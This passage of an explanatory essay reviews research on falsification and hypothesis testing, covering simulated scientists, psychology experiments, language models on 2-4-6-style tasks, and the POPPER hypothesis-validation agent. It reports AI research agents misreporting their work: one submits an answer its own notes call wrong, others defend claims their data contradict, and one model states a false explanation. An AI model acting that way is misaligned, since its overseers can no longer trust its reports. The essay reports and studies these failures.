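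### Was it really falsification?

Popper wanted scientists to work out what a theory forbids and then look for it, but the artificial scientists went back to cases that their theories had already explained badly. A reader called Finn made this objection in the comments on *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?*, Jessica Hullman's blog post about the preprint. Finn pointed out that a falsifier might test more extreme values than anyone had tried, which would make the strategy more like novelty seeking, the runner-up in the simulations.

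Dubova replied that scientific theories are rarely logical statements that a single observation can refute, and that measuring degrees of failure should help falsification because it gives the learner more information than a pass or fail. This fairly defends how the simulation measures failure, but it doesn't address which tests the simulated scientists choose. For example, someone whose rule has just failed on 2, 4, 7 doesn't learn much by trying a similar triple such as 3, 5, 8.

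The simulation doesn't test expected information gain either. Its strategy of settling disagreements also differs from query by committee, a similar method in which several models vote on cases nobody has labelled yet. The artificial scientists looked for disagreement among cases they had already seen, and then experimented nearby. In slides for a talk, *Against theory-motivated experimentation*, Dubova says that the strategies scientists try to follow don't correspond to the active learning methods that work.

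Dubova and colleagues consider those methods fragile anyway. For example, if 16-year-olds were closest to the average human height, you could estimate the average quickly by measuring only them. But if you were wrong that they were close to average, measuring more of them wouldn't reveal the mistake.

### Is the artificial world too simple?

Finn also objected that the artificial world turns science into a statistical problem. Somebody has already decided which measurements matter, every measurement counts equally, and nothing causes anything else. It isn't surprising that random sampling gives the best overall picture in those conditions, especially since it collects cases in much the same way as the final evaluation does.

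Real scientists first have to decide what to measure. Hullman notes that you can't sample at random from a set of possible experiments without some theory of what belongs in the set. Dubova answered that scientists designing an experiment usually have a limited list of things they could vary, and that she knew of no practical way to simulate an unlimited list.

The problem that Dubova and colleagues describe seems to occur in real research. Another reader of the post, Sandro, gave an example from studies of whether people in strategic games behave as Nash equilibrium theory predicts, with each player making the best response to the others. Researchers who believed the theory chose games in which it worked, and sceptics chose games in which it failed. Both groups kept finding what they expected until some researchers proposed testing the theory on randomly selected games.

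Dubova and colleagues themselves raise another objection, which is that they judged every scientist's theory against the whole simulated world, although real scientists specialise. Someone who studies only birds can have a good theory of birds and a bad one of fish.

*Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) removed this disadvantage in a similar simulation by judging each theory only on the part of the world that its community studied. The simulated scientists still overestimated how good their theories were, and did so more when they preferred to copy colleagues who seemed successful. So specialisation alone doesn't explain the false sense of success. But the study compared ways of copying colleagues, so its results don't show whether specialists should choose experiments at random.

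According to the Santa Fe Institute, even Dubova doesn't yet recommend that scientists abandon planned experiments. Planned experiments may be cheaper or faster, but the simulation assigned every observation the same cost.

### The same contest with models of the mind

Musslick, Hewson and colleagues (2023), in *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research*, tested whether random choice would also work best in a more realistic world. Dubova was one of the researchers, so this isn't an independent replication.

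Musslick and colleagues replaced the clusters with four established models of how people sort objects into categories, choose between gambles, switch between tasks, and perform the Stroop task, in which they name the ink colour of a word like "GREEN" printed in red. The program used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to predict the models' responses. It ran ten experiments in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers repeated this 20 times for each combination of model and strategy.

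Their version of falsification is closer to what Finn wanted. A neural network learned from past errors to predict how wrong the theory would be in any possible experiment, and the program ran the experiments with the largest predicted errors. It could therefore look for the theory's failures in experiments unlike any it had already run.

Falsification still did worse than random choice on three of the four models, with errors 25%, 23% and 4% larger. On the fourth, which chose between gambles, its error was 2% smaller. That advantage doesn't mean much, because the average squared error was still about 0.39, while predicting a probability of 50% every time can't give an error above 0.25. The regression apparently failed to capture how the model chose between gambles, whichever experiments the program ran.

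Choosing experiments on which two versions of the theory disagreed did worse than random choice on all four models. Uncertainty sampling, which picks the experiments whose outcomes are least certain under the theory, did worse on one model and tied on the other three. Novelty seeking tied on all four.

Musslick and colleagues think that the theory-driven strategies lost because they explored too few kinds of experiment. Their maps of the chosen experiments support this, since falsification and disagreement both produced tight clusters. Their statistical evidence is less convincing. They report a correlation of 0.51 between a program's final error and the variety of the responses it collected, which means that more variety went with *larger* errors. This probably reflects differences between the four models, because the ones with more varied responses were harder to predict. Uncertainty sampling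 collected far less varied responses than random choice, yet usually did just as well.

### What decides the winner?

Which rule works best depends partly on how easily the learner can come up with hypotheses. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026) built a shopping assistant that asks questions to work out which product a customer wants. A language model suggests the questions, and the assistant asks the one with the highest expected information gain. The assistant has a complete list of products from the start, so an informative answer can't leave it without hypotheses. It found the right product more often than language models that chose their own questions, but the comparison didn't include random questions.

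The order of the evidence matters when a learner can consider only a few hypotheses at a time. Piriyakulkij and colleagues describe an experiment in which people saw numbers that fitted a hidden rule. Those who saw 30, 31, 33 first tended to settle on "numbers around 30" and kept to it when 24, 21, 36 and 39 followed. Those who saw 31 near the end settled on "multiples of 3" and ignored the exception. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in either order if you consider every hypothesis throughout. A program that could keep only a limited number of hypotheses made the same mistake as people, and lowering the limit from 70 to 20 made the mistake worse. A test that is useful later can therefore be harmful early on.

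It also matters whether the learner can express the truth. If your theory of braking distance can be a curve of the right kind, any three exact measurements at different speeds will give you the correct formula. If it can only be a straight line, the speeds you choose determine which wrong formula you get, so they need to represent the speeds you care about.

This helps to explain why the simulations disagree about random choice. The artificial scientists had to reduce up to 100 measurements to a few numbers, and the regression could only approximate the models of behaviour. Like a straight line fitted to a curve, neither could fully capture what it was describing. Chari and Pattanaik's program could write any of its 12 hidden rules in Python, and in that simulation choosing informative tests sometimes beat choosing at random.

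The result also depends on which cases count towards the score. In *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026), AI agents and people tried to discover hidden rules about scenes made of coloured blocks. They built new scenes, predicted whether each would fit the rule, and then found out if they were right. The most accurate agent got 81% of its predictions right but won 16% of its games. Another agent got 71% right and won 92%. People got 54% right and won 73% of a smaller set of games.

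The agent that won 92% had a big advantage, because its designers had given it the language in which the rules were written. But it also chose scenes that would distinguish between the rules still possible. The outcomes of such scenes are hard to predict, so a learner who chooses tests well should expect to get many predictions wrong. Agents that relied on vision-language models (language models that can also interpret images) proposed scenes less informative than random ones.

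## Do language models test hypotheses the way people do?

Language models proposed uninformative scenes in ZendoWorld, but that doesn't show whether they make the same kinds of mistakes as people. Several researchers have tested this by giving models versions of the puzzles that psychologists use. Developers have released stronger models since these studies, so the success rates below describe only the models named.

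### The 2-4-6 task with new rules

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted Wason's 2-4-6 task. A model sees one triple that fits a hidden rule and guesses the rule. In each of 45 rounds, it then proposes a triple, learns whether it fits the rule, and guesses again. Nobody tells the model whether its guesses are right, and it succeeds if any guess is correct.

Each starting triple fits four rules, and each rule is the hidden one in a separate game. For example, −1, −21, −81 fits "all the numbers end in 1", "all the numbers are negative", "the numbers decrease" and "the third number is the smallest". If the last of these is the hidden rule and a model guesses "the numbers decrease", every decreasing triple it proposes, such as 9, 5, 1, will get a yes. To discover that its guess is wrong, it needs to try a triple like 5, 9, 1, which doesn't decrease but still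 ends with its smallest number.

Jhaveri and colleagues tested eight models: Qwen3 in three sizes, QwQ-32B, Llama 3.3 70B, a version of DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran the Qwen3 models with and without step-by-step reasoning, making eleven set-ups that each played 80 games. The smallest Qwen3 model succeeded in 6% of games without reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 73%, or 78% with prompts designed to reduce confirmation bias.

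In all eleven set-ups, most tests were positive. Between 12% and 42% were negative, depending on the set-up, meaning that the model tested a triple that didn't fit its latest guess. Models that made more negative tests tended to find more rules, and the same was true of Wason's students.

GPT-4o's results show that a model can gain little from its own tests. It found the rule in nine of 80 games, each time with its first guess, before running any tests. In each of the other 71 games, it ran 45 tests without finding the rule.

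These success rates aren't comparable with those of Wason's students, who announced a rule only when they felt confident of it. A model in this experiment can name a different rule every round and succeed without ever settling on the right one.

### More reasoning, fewer negative tests

The three Qwen3 models complicate the link between negative tests and success.

| Model | Success without reasoning | Success with reasoning | Negative tests without reasoning | Negative tests with reasoning |
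|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 26% | 13% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 42% | 16% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 33% | 12% |

Reasoning helped all three models find more rules, even though it at least halved their share of negative tests. Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that the improvement did not come from less confirmation bias.

One possible explanation is that some negative tests are accidents. A model that answers without reasoning might guess "all the numbers are prime" and then propose a triple containing 4 by mistake, which counts as a negative test. Reasoning also helps with other parts of the game, such as noticing what the accepted triples have in common and thinking of a new rule. The share of negative tests is therefore a poor way to compare models that differ in other abilities.

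### Trying human remedies on models

Jhaveri and colleagues also tried two prompts based on methods that had helped people. They told the model to think in opposites in one prompt and to find two rules, DAX and MED, in the other. The table shows average success rates.

| Set-ups | Ordinary prompt | Opposites prompt | Two-rule prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

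Jhaveri and colleagues summarise the effect as a rise from 42% to 56%, which matches the average for the set-ups with reasoning. Across all eleven set-ups, the average rises from 32% to 39%. The two-rule prompt made models without reasoning worse, perhaps because they had to state two rules each time without space to reason first.

With reasoning, both prompts also led to more negative tests on average, which fits the idea that confirmation bias had been limiting the models' success. But the opposites prompt raised QwQ-32B's success from 50% to 59% with almost no change in its share of negative tests.

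The effects also depended on the kind of rule. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two-rule prompt raised success from 40% to 93% on rules about positive and negative numbers, but lowered it from 87% to 53% on rules about odd and even numbers. The opposites prompt left success at 40% on the positive and negative rules and raised it from 87% to 93% on the odd and even rules. There were only 15 games of each kind, but differences this large suggest that the prompts steer models towards particular triples and rules, as well as making them more likely to try to refute a guess.

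### Training the habit into a model

A user can't always supply a special prompt, so Jhaveri and colleagues tried to train a model to test hypotheses this way without one. They had the model play 1,600 games with the opposites prompt and saved its reasoning and proposed triple from every test, which gave them 72,000 examples. They then trained the same model to give these kinds of responses to the ordinary prompt, and tested it on rules that weren't in the training games.

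Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 41% to 64%. Qwen3-8B's rose from 21% to 35%, which just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). The smaller model reached 59% when it learned from the larger one's games with the opposites prompt.

In another version, Qwen3-8B learned from the larger model's games with the ordinary prompt. Its success rate still doubled, to 44%, but its share of negative tests did not rise significantly. The larger model made hardly any negative tests, so Qwen3-8B must have learned something else, such as which positive tests to make or how to use the answers.

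Jhaveri and colleagues then tested whether training on number triples helped with other tasks, including the blicket test, which psychologists designed to study how children learn about causes. The player puts different combinations of objects on a machine to find out which ones, called blickets, can turn it on. The player must also work out whether the machine needs at least one blicket, all of them or exactly one. After the training, Qwen3-32B's success rate on this task rose from 57% to 77%. Qwen3-8B's went from 32% to 34%, which could easily be chance.

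The other task was competition mathematics, where the models could try again up to five times after a wrong answer. This time the smaller model improved with training, from solving 33% of problems to 60% on one set and from 30% to 40% on another. Both differences were only just significant (p-values of about 0.04). The larger model's gains were too small to distinguish from chance, perhaps because it was already solving most of the problems.

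Neither model clearly improved on both tasks. The mathematics result is also weak evidence about how models choose what to check, because the models didn't choose any evidence. The experimenters told them their answers were wrong, and they only had to try a different approach.

### Games that start with a guess that is too narrow

Klayman and Ha showed that whether negative tests help depends on how the guess relates to the target rule. Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) designed the games in *FALSIFYBENCH* to control this relation, which they point out Jhaveri and colleagues did not track.

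Each game has a hidden category, such as "animal", and starts with three things from a narrower category within it, such as "vertebrate". The player proposes three more things at a time and learns whether they all belong to the hidden category. It can also guess the category and learn whether it is right. It has 20 turns. Bertolazzi and colleagues used word categories partly because models have very likely read about the original 2-4-6 task.

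The starting examples lead players to guess a category that is too narrow, so refuting the guess usually takes a negative test.

The twelve models were GPT-5.2-Chat, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3.5-9B, MiniMax-M2.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Small, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5. GPT-5.2-Chat won the most games, 75 out of 100, and GPT-5 nano won the fewest, 12. Models that made more positive tests tended to win fewer games (correlation −0.78). About 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive, compared with 66% to 82% for models without reasoning.

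A test counted as positive if the player's stated hypothesis and reasons suggested that the player expected a yes. In Wason's records, it was often unclear whether a participant expected a yes. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice, but they at least make it possible to distinguish a positive test from an attempt to avoid refutation.

Bertolazzi and colleagues then had GPT-5 mini label how the hypothesis related to the target at every test. For almost all the models, the hypothesis was too narrow more than half the time, as the design intended. Llama 4 Maverick's tests refuted its hypothesis 18% of the time, compared with 49.5% for GPT-5.2-Chat and 59% for GPT-OSS-20B. Models that made more positive tests refuted far fewer of their hypotheses (a correlation of −0.94).

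That correlation mostly confirms that the games worked as planned. It is weak evidence about whether negative tests would help in games where the first guess is too broad. GPT-OSS-20B refuted hypotheses more often than GPT-5.2-Chat but won fewer games, so refuting hypotheses wasn't enough to win.

The link between positive tests and losing also held within individual models. For example, 20% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive in games it won and 50% in games it lost. But the difficulty of the games may explain some of this link. The category "artifact", meaning anything people make, was by far the hardest for the models, and they made the most positive tests there. In hard games, a model may run out of good ideas and start making positive tests of bad ones.

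### Losing with the right evidence

A player can refute many hypotheses and still fail, as GPT-5.2-Chat did in one game. The hidden category was "artifact", and the examples were a relay, a primary coil and a solenoid, which are all electrical parts. The model started with "devices that use electromagnetic coils" and soon made good negative tests. It tried a capacitor, a resistor and a diode, got a yes, and dropped coils from its hypothesis. It then tried a gear, a spring and a pulley, got another yes, and dropped electricity too.

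By its tenth turn, the model had learned that a rock, a tree and a river did not all fit, and it guessed "man-made components of engineered systems". That guess was wrong only because it was too narrow. Four turns later, a desk, a sofa and a lamp got a yes, which showed that the category went beyond machines and their parts. The model never guessed "man-made objects", which would have won the game.

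Instead, the model tried hypotheses about spelling and sound. To test whether the words contained the letter "o", it proposed "chair", "car" and "computer". The answer was yes, which refuted the hypothesis, since only "computer" contains an "o". The model then gave "contains the letter 'o'" as its answer, with the false explanation that all three words had one. It later tried syllable count and words ending in a consonant, then ran out of turns.

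Nine of the model's 14 tests in this game were negative. It gathered the evidence it needed but misread one answer and failed to think of the right category.

Hypotheses about the words themselves appeared in 92% of the games GPT-5.2-Chat lost and in nearly all of those GLM-5 lost. In lost games, most models were also more likely to have hypotheses that only partly overlapped with the target, rather than ones that were too narrow. Positive tests can also refute partly overlapping hypotheses, so these losses are harder to blame on too few negative tests.

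### When does a model think it knows?

Wason thought that his students had announced their rules too early. In *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?* (2026), Louapre studied when language models choose to announce a rule, using a card game called Eleusis. The model plays one card at a time to work out a secret rule, such as "colours must alternate", and learns whether the rule allows each card. Each turn, it also states its best guess and its confidence, and decides whether to submit the guess.

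Each turn of delay costs one point and a wrong guess costs two. If p is the probability that a guess is right, submitting it is worthwhile when:

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 2

This is true when p is more than two-thirds. A player that is 80% confident should therefore submit its guess, if its confidence is accurate. But when models said they were 80% confident, they were often right only about 20% of the time. At that accuracy, submitting a guess would lose 1.4 points on average.

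Louapre tested eleven models, including one at two levels of reasoning, on 26 rules. All of them were overconfident, although most partly compensated by rarely submitting a guess until they were at least 80% or 90% confident. Claude Opus 4.5 got the highest average score, 17.0. GPT-5.2's confidence matched its accuracy most closely, and it eventually solved 95% of rounds, but it lost points by waiting an average of 3.5 turns to submit the right rule after finding it.

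The models also made their rules too complicated. In one round, the rule was that ranks come in pairs, such as two sixes followed by two nines. Claude Haiku 4.5 found this pattern but added conditions about suits and about how often each rank could appear. Needless conditions like these tend to make a hypothesis too narrow, and positive tests cannot reveal this error.

Models were slower to find "no spades" than "only spades", averaging 20 points for the first and 25 for the second. The two rules are equally simple, but "no spades" allows three-quarters of the cards. This may mean that models, like people, start with rules that cover few cases, though one pair of rules is weak evidence.

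Louapre didn't analyse whether the models chose cards to fit their hypotheses, and didn't have people play for comparison. The study therefore shows overconfidence, which people also have, but doesn't show that confirmation bias caused it.

### A diagnosis that doesn't always fit

*Numberwang*, an earlier small pilot study that eggsyntax and ncase (2025) posted on the Alignment Forum, did identify confirmation bias as the problem. Eleven models looked for rules about lists of whole numbers. They started with three examples and could propose five lists in each of up to 19 rounds. The prompt included instructions to try to falsify their hypotheses and to "Avoid confirmation bias!"

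On average, the models found 11% of the ten rules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found four, o1-preview found three, and four models found none. eggsyntax and ncase thought the main problem, apart from badly formatted answers, was confirmation bias, because the models kept failing to try to refute their hypotheses despite the instructions. Some models also kept a refuted hypothesis by adding special cases, as many of Dunbar's participants did.

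However, the published record of one of o1-preview's failures suggests a different problem. The rule was that the number of items in the list must be prime. The three examples had five, three and seven items, but none of the 20 lists the model tested had more than three. It tried negative numbers, fractions, repeated numbers and an empty list, and several of these refuted its hypotheses. With 15 rounds unused, it then announced that any list of at least two whole numbers would fit.

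That rule is too broad, so refuting it required a *positive* test. Any list of four whole numbers would have fitted the model's rule and received the answer "no". The model needed to try longer lists, and telling it to look harder for cases that broke its rule would not have helped.

### Confirming the rule or matching its words?

Choices in Wason's four-card selection task can also have more than one explanation. People who turn over the A and the 2 may be looking for a case that confirms the rule about vowels and even numbers, or they may simply be picking the cards named in the rule, a habit psychologists call matching bias.

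Adding "not" to the rule separates the two explanations. If the rule is "If there is a vowel on one side, then there is *not* an even number on the other side", someone looking for confirmation should choose the A and the 7. Someone matching cards to the words in the rule will still choose the A and the 2, which are now the correct cards.

In *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026) used this method to test nine models from the gpt-oss, Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 families. They wrote 80 problems with arbitrary rules like the one above and 80 with rules about what somebody must or must not do. Each set included rules with "not" in the first half, the second half, both or neither.

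The errors looked more like matching, which means choosing the cards a rule names, than confirmation. For example, with rules about what somebody must do, Llama 3.3 70B turned over the unnecessary card that would confirm the rule in 62.5% of problems where the rule named that card, but never when it didn't. Gemma 3 27B showed the same pattern with arbitrary rules, at 70% and 2.5%. Confirmation bias should have led the models to choose the card about equally often in both cases.

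Unlike the other models, the four that reason step by step chose the unnecessary card slightly more often when an arbitrary rule didn't name it. For the two most accurate, gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3-32B, this happened mostly when both halves of the rule contained "not". They still nearly always chose the two correct cards, but often added a third. This looks more like trouble with double negatives than like either bias.

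All nine models also did better on rules about what somebody must do than on arbitrary rules, by 5 to 45 percentage points depending on the model and prompt. With the basic prompt, gpt-oss-120B got all of the rules about what somebody must do right and 70% of the arbitrary ones. People show a similar advantage.

Cosmides attributed the human advantage to an evolved ability to detect cheaters. Language models have no such evolutionary history, although they learn from text by people who do. Many of the rules Abe and colleagues used, such as "If the lamp is on, then the visitor must enter the room," also have nothing to do with cheating. The wording of the cards might explain some of the difference. The card "Document not filed" plainly describes a violation, while a model that sees "Bicycle" has to work out that a bicycle isn't a musical instrument.

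### Do models fail for the same reasons as people?

Thinking in opposites helps both people and models, but this doesn't show that their similar behaviour has the same cause. The method would help any learner whose guesses are too narrow, whatever made them narrow.

Models may plausibly have learned positive testing from text that people wrote, but none of these experiments varied the training text, so they can't confirm this. Abe and colleagues likewise leave open whether the errors on the selection task come from the training data, the models' design or earlier exposure to similar problems.

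Memory of the famous puzzles is a less likely cause of failures on new ones. Descriptions of the 2-4-6 task usually explain the trick, so a model that recognised the task should test more examples that don't fit its hypothesis. Familiarity is a better reason to distrust a model's success on the original puzzles.

The evidence is strongest that the models come up with too few hypotheses. In an extra experiment, Jhaveri and colleagues gave the three Qwen3 models a list of 12 possible rules and told them that all were equally likely. With only four tests, the models found the rule in 69% to 79% of games, compared with 21% to 41% in the main experiment, where they had 45 tests but no list.

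The two figures overstate the benefit of the list, because with five guesses the models could have found the right rule among 12 about 42% of the time by luck. Still, negative tests seemed to matter less once the models had the list. The opposites prompt raised Qwen3-14B's share of negative tests from 47% to 66%, but its success rate stayed at 79%. Qwen3-32B's share rose from 50% to 67%, and its success rate went from 77% to 79%. People also choose tests well when they know all the possibilities, as they did when looking for the working switch among six.

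People run short of hypotheses partly because they can keep only a few in mind. In the main experiment, Jhaveri and colleagues imposed a similar limit on the models by deleting their reasoning after each turn and keeping only their guesses, their tests and the answers. A model that had considered five rules in one turn had to think of them again in the next. Navarro and Perfors assumed much the same limits for their human learner, who remembers all the data but few of the hypotheses. Repeating the games without deleting the reasoning would show how many of the models' failures come from this limit.

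## Does building falsification into AI research agents help?

The models in those number games lost their reasoning after every turn. Research agents normally keep both their reasoning and their test results, so forgetting should be less of a problem for them. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examined what agents without built-in falsification do with evidence.

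The study included more than 25,000 agent runs on tasks from eight areas of science. Some tasks, such as simulating how a material melts, mainly required following a procedure. Others, such as identifying the metal ions in a solution, required the agent to form hypotheses and design tests to tell them apart. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or gpt-oss-120b, all of which newer models have since overtaken.

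### What agents do with evidence

In 68% of the records that Ríos-García and colleagues analysed, the agent collected some evidence and never used it. The agent revised a hypothesis in response to a refutation in only 26% of records.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule. Its candidate was an isopropyl ester, and it simulated the measurements that this compound should produce. The simulation showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real measurement showed three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but submitted that answer anyway, on the grounds that simulations can have errors. The simulation could have been wrong, since a failed prediction can result from a faulty assumption in the test rather than a false hypothesis (the Duhem-Quine problem), but the agent did not check.

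The percentages come from 626 records, not from all 25,000 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in each record as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements and so on, then marked the links between them, such as a piece of evidence contradicting a hypothesis. A program searched the resulting diagrams for patterns, and the table shows how often some of them appeared.

| Pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
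|---|---|---|---|
| Some evidence never used | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Some hypothesis never tested | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| A refutation led to a revision | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| A contradiction left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| Commitment with no contrary evidence | 6% | 13% | 9% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised its hypotheses most often but also left evidence unused most often, probably because it ran more tests. If an agent uses 95% of its results, it has a 23% chance of leaving at least one unused after five tests and a 64% chance after 20. The labelling rules also counted every tool reply as evidence, however trivial. That may be why unused evidence was more common in tasks that only required following a procedure (82%) than in those that required hypotheses (60%).

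The 26% figure is a share of all records, including those in which the agent never encountered a refutation, so it doesn't mean that agents ignored three-quarters of refutations. The behavior in the last row of the table is the closest to confirmation bias, and it was fairly rare. These agents seem to have been careless with evidence more often than they were one-sided.

Using a language model to label the records adds further doubt, particularly because Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled its own records as well as other models'. Three experts approved 95.7% of its labels for 25 records, but they were judging labels the model had already supplied, which is easier than labelling from scratch. They also rarely agreed on which labels were wrong, and their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.067. Ríos-García and colleagues correctly reply that kappa is misleading when nearly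 every label is right, but in that case the check provides little evidence about the difficult cases.

Their appendix also conflicts with the table. It gives the share of records with a revision after a refutation as 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o, while the table gives 41% and 21%. The examples show that these failures happen, but there is little reason to trust the exact rates.

*Position*, a paper about AI scientists that defend claims their own data contradict, reports on 28 attempts by agents to rediscover a known way of identifying particles. In 8 of them, the agents got results that looked right by reasoning that failed when conditions changed. When researchers gave five agents partly misleading advice, all five rejected the false part because of the evidence, but one still defended its final choice with physics that didn't fit its own data.

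### Can better software fix this?

Ríos-García and colleagues think the problem lies in the language models. In their statistical analysis, a model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, while the software that ran the model in a loop accounted for 1.5%. They conclude that changing this software alone can't solve the problem.

However, they compared only two simple kinds of software, which differed mainly in how the model called tools. Neither required the model to test a hypothesis or respond to a refutation, so the 1.5% is weak evidence about software designed to do so.

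In another experiment, they started agents partway through earlier runs, so that each agent inherited the previous one's reasoning and results. In the tasks that required hypotheses, inheriting the first steps of a successful run didn't help. Inheriting the last steps of a failed run cut the success rate to 12% or less in two kinds of task. Agents apparently have trouble abandoning a wrong line of reasoning once it is in their records.

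### How POPPER tests a hypothesis

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces software that gives the agent less freedom. The software is called POPPER, but it is unrelated to Cropper and Morel's rule-learning program of the same name.

Somebody gives POPPER a hypothesis, such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", a protein that immune cells use to communicate. Its opposite, that the gene has no such effect, is the null hypothesis. POPPER then repeats these steps:

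1. A design agent proposes a test. It can see what kinds of data are available and how earlier tests turned out, but not the data themselves.
2. A second model scores the test's relevance, and POPPER discards it if the score is too low.
3. An execution agent writes and runs a program to carry out the test. This produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect.
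4. POPPER converts the p-value into an e-value, multiplies it by the e-values from earlier tests, and stops if the product is large enough.

The last step deals with a problem that arises whenever a tester can keep running tests until one succeeds. If you run five independent tests of a false hypothesis and accept it when any p-value is below 0.1, you have a 41% chance of accepting it.

An e-value is like the payout from a £1 bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the payout averages no more than £1. You can put your winnings from each bet into the next, which is why e-values can be multiplied. The chance of reaching £10 is then at most one in ten, because a higher chance would make the average payout more than £1. In general:

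Accept the hypothesis if e₁ × e₂ × e₃ × … ≥ 1 ÷ α

Here α is the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false hypothesis. Huang and colleagues set it to 0.1, so the product has to reach 10. Their formula for the conversion has an adjustable constant, and their printed results match this version of it:

e = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

A p-value of 0.25 gives an e-value of 1, which leaves the product unchanged. A p-value of 1 halves it. A single test can reach 10 only if its p-value is 0.0025 or less. The threshold is this strict because the method allows testing to continue after a disappointing result.

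### The ZAP70 example

Huang and colleagues print the p-values and the running product for ZAP70. The e-values in this table follow from the formula.

| Round | Question | p-value | e-value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the ZAP70 protein bind to proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Is ZAP70 active in the same tissues as genes in that pathway? | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
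| 3 | Do gene variants that affect ZAP70 also affect the pathway? | none | none printed | none printed |
| 4 | Do rare variants of ZAP70 go with differences in immunity? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.78 |

Round 3 produced no result. If POPPER had skipped it, the final product would have been 2.67 × 23.1, or about 61.5. The printed product, 30.78, is half of that, so POPPER must have treated the missing result as a p-value of 1.

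An example of how this can happen is in the log for another gene, LCP2. The execution agent looked at a shortened list of gene names, wrongly concluded that LCP2 wasn't in the data, and reported a p-value of 1 because it couldn't do the test. The algorithm that Huang and colleagues describe is supposed to leave out failed tests. Counting them with a p-value of 1 is cautious, since it can't help a false hypothesis, but it makes true ones harder to accept. It made no difference for ZAP70, because both totals are well above 10.

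A run on a third gene, GRAP2, has a more serious problem. Its four p-values were 0.031, 0.183, 0.028 and 0.056, and the product of the corresponding e-values reached 20.9. But three of the four tests measured almost the same thing, the correlation between the activity of GRAP2 and of the interleukin-2 gene across tissues. The second of the three adjusted for another gene, and the third compared the correlation with those of random genes. All three used the same data set.

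Multiplying e-values is valid only if each one would still average at most 1 under the null hypothesis, given the earlier results. If one test finds that two genes are correlated in a data set, another test of their correlation in the same data will probably find it too. The conclusion that GRAP2 regulates interleukin-2 was right according to the benchmark, but the combined e-value of 20.9 overstates the evidence for it.

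### How well does POPPER work?

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on 86 hypotheses from published research in six fields, and on 20 genes that a laboratory screen had linked to interleukin-2. They created false hypotheses by shuffling the data to remove any real relationships. The table compares POPPER, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with altered versions of it and two ordinary agents.

| Method | False accepted, six fields | False accepted, interleukin-2 | True accepted, six fields | True accepted, interleukin-2 |
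|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 63.8% | 58.0% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 61.0% | 89.7% |
| POPPER with an older way of combining p-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 74.1% | 80.0% |
| Agent that revises its own analysis | 11.7% | 10.0% | 47.6% | 18.3% |
| Agent that alternates reasoning and code | 7.8% | 0% | 38.3% | 1.0% |

POPPER accepted about as many false hypotheses as its 10% limit allows, and many more true ones than the ordinary agents did. These error rates include any harm from reusing data, as happened in the GRAP2 run. Removing either the relevance check or the e-values made POPPER accept many more false hypotheses about interleukin-2.

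The mathematical guarantee still depends on the language model. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER accepted 78% of the false hypotheses about interleukin-2. The guarantee assumes that each test is relevant and each p-value is valid, and a weak model can get both wrong. Even the stronger model sometimes did. In one false positive, the design agent proposed testing whether variants near the gene RAB39A affected immune traits linked to interleukin-2. The execution agent instead tested whether they affected the activity of RAB39A, and got a tiny p-value that had nothing to do with interleukin-2.

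Huang and colleagues also compared POPPER with nine computational biologists, who each tested two hypotheses about interleukin-2. POPPER worked 9.7 times as fast, and the differences in accuracy weren't statistically significant. But with only nine true and nine false hypotheses, a single answer changed the rate for either group by 11 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a large difference.

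POPPER limits how often it accepts a false hypothesis, but most of the hypotheses it accepts can still be false. Suppose a language model generates 1,000 hypotheses like those about interleukin-2, and 50 of them are true. POPPER would accept about 29 of the true ones and 78 of the 950 false ones, so nearly three-quarters of the hypotheses it accepted would be false. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest stricter corrections when testing many hypotheses.

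### Which hypothesis is POPPER trying to refute?

A scientist following Popper's advice would try to refute the idea that ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2. POPPER instead tests the null hypothesis that ZAP70 doesn't regulate it, so rejecting the null supports the original idea.

The psychologist Paul Meehl criticised this practice in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967). A theory in physics often predicts a particular number, so more precise measurements make the test harder to pass. A theory in psychology often predicts only that two groups will differ. Almost any two groups differ at least slightly, so more precise measurements make the test easier to pass, even if the theory is wrong. Meehl argued that if the theory also predicts which group will score higher, its chance of passing by luck approaches 50%.

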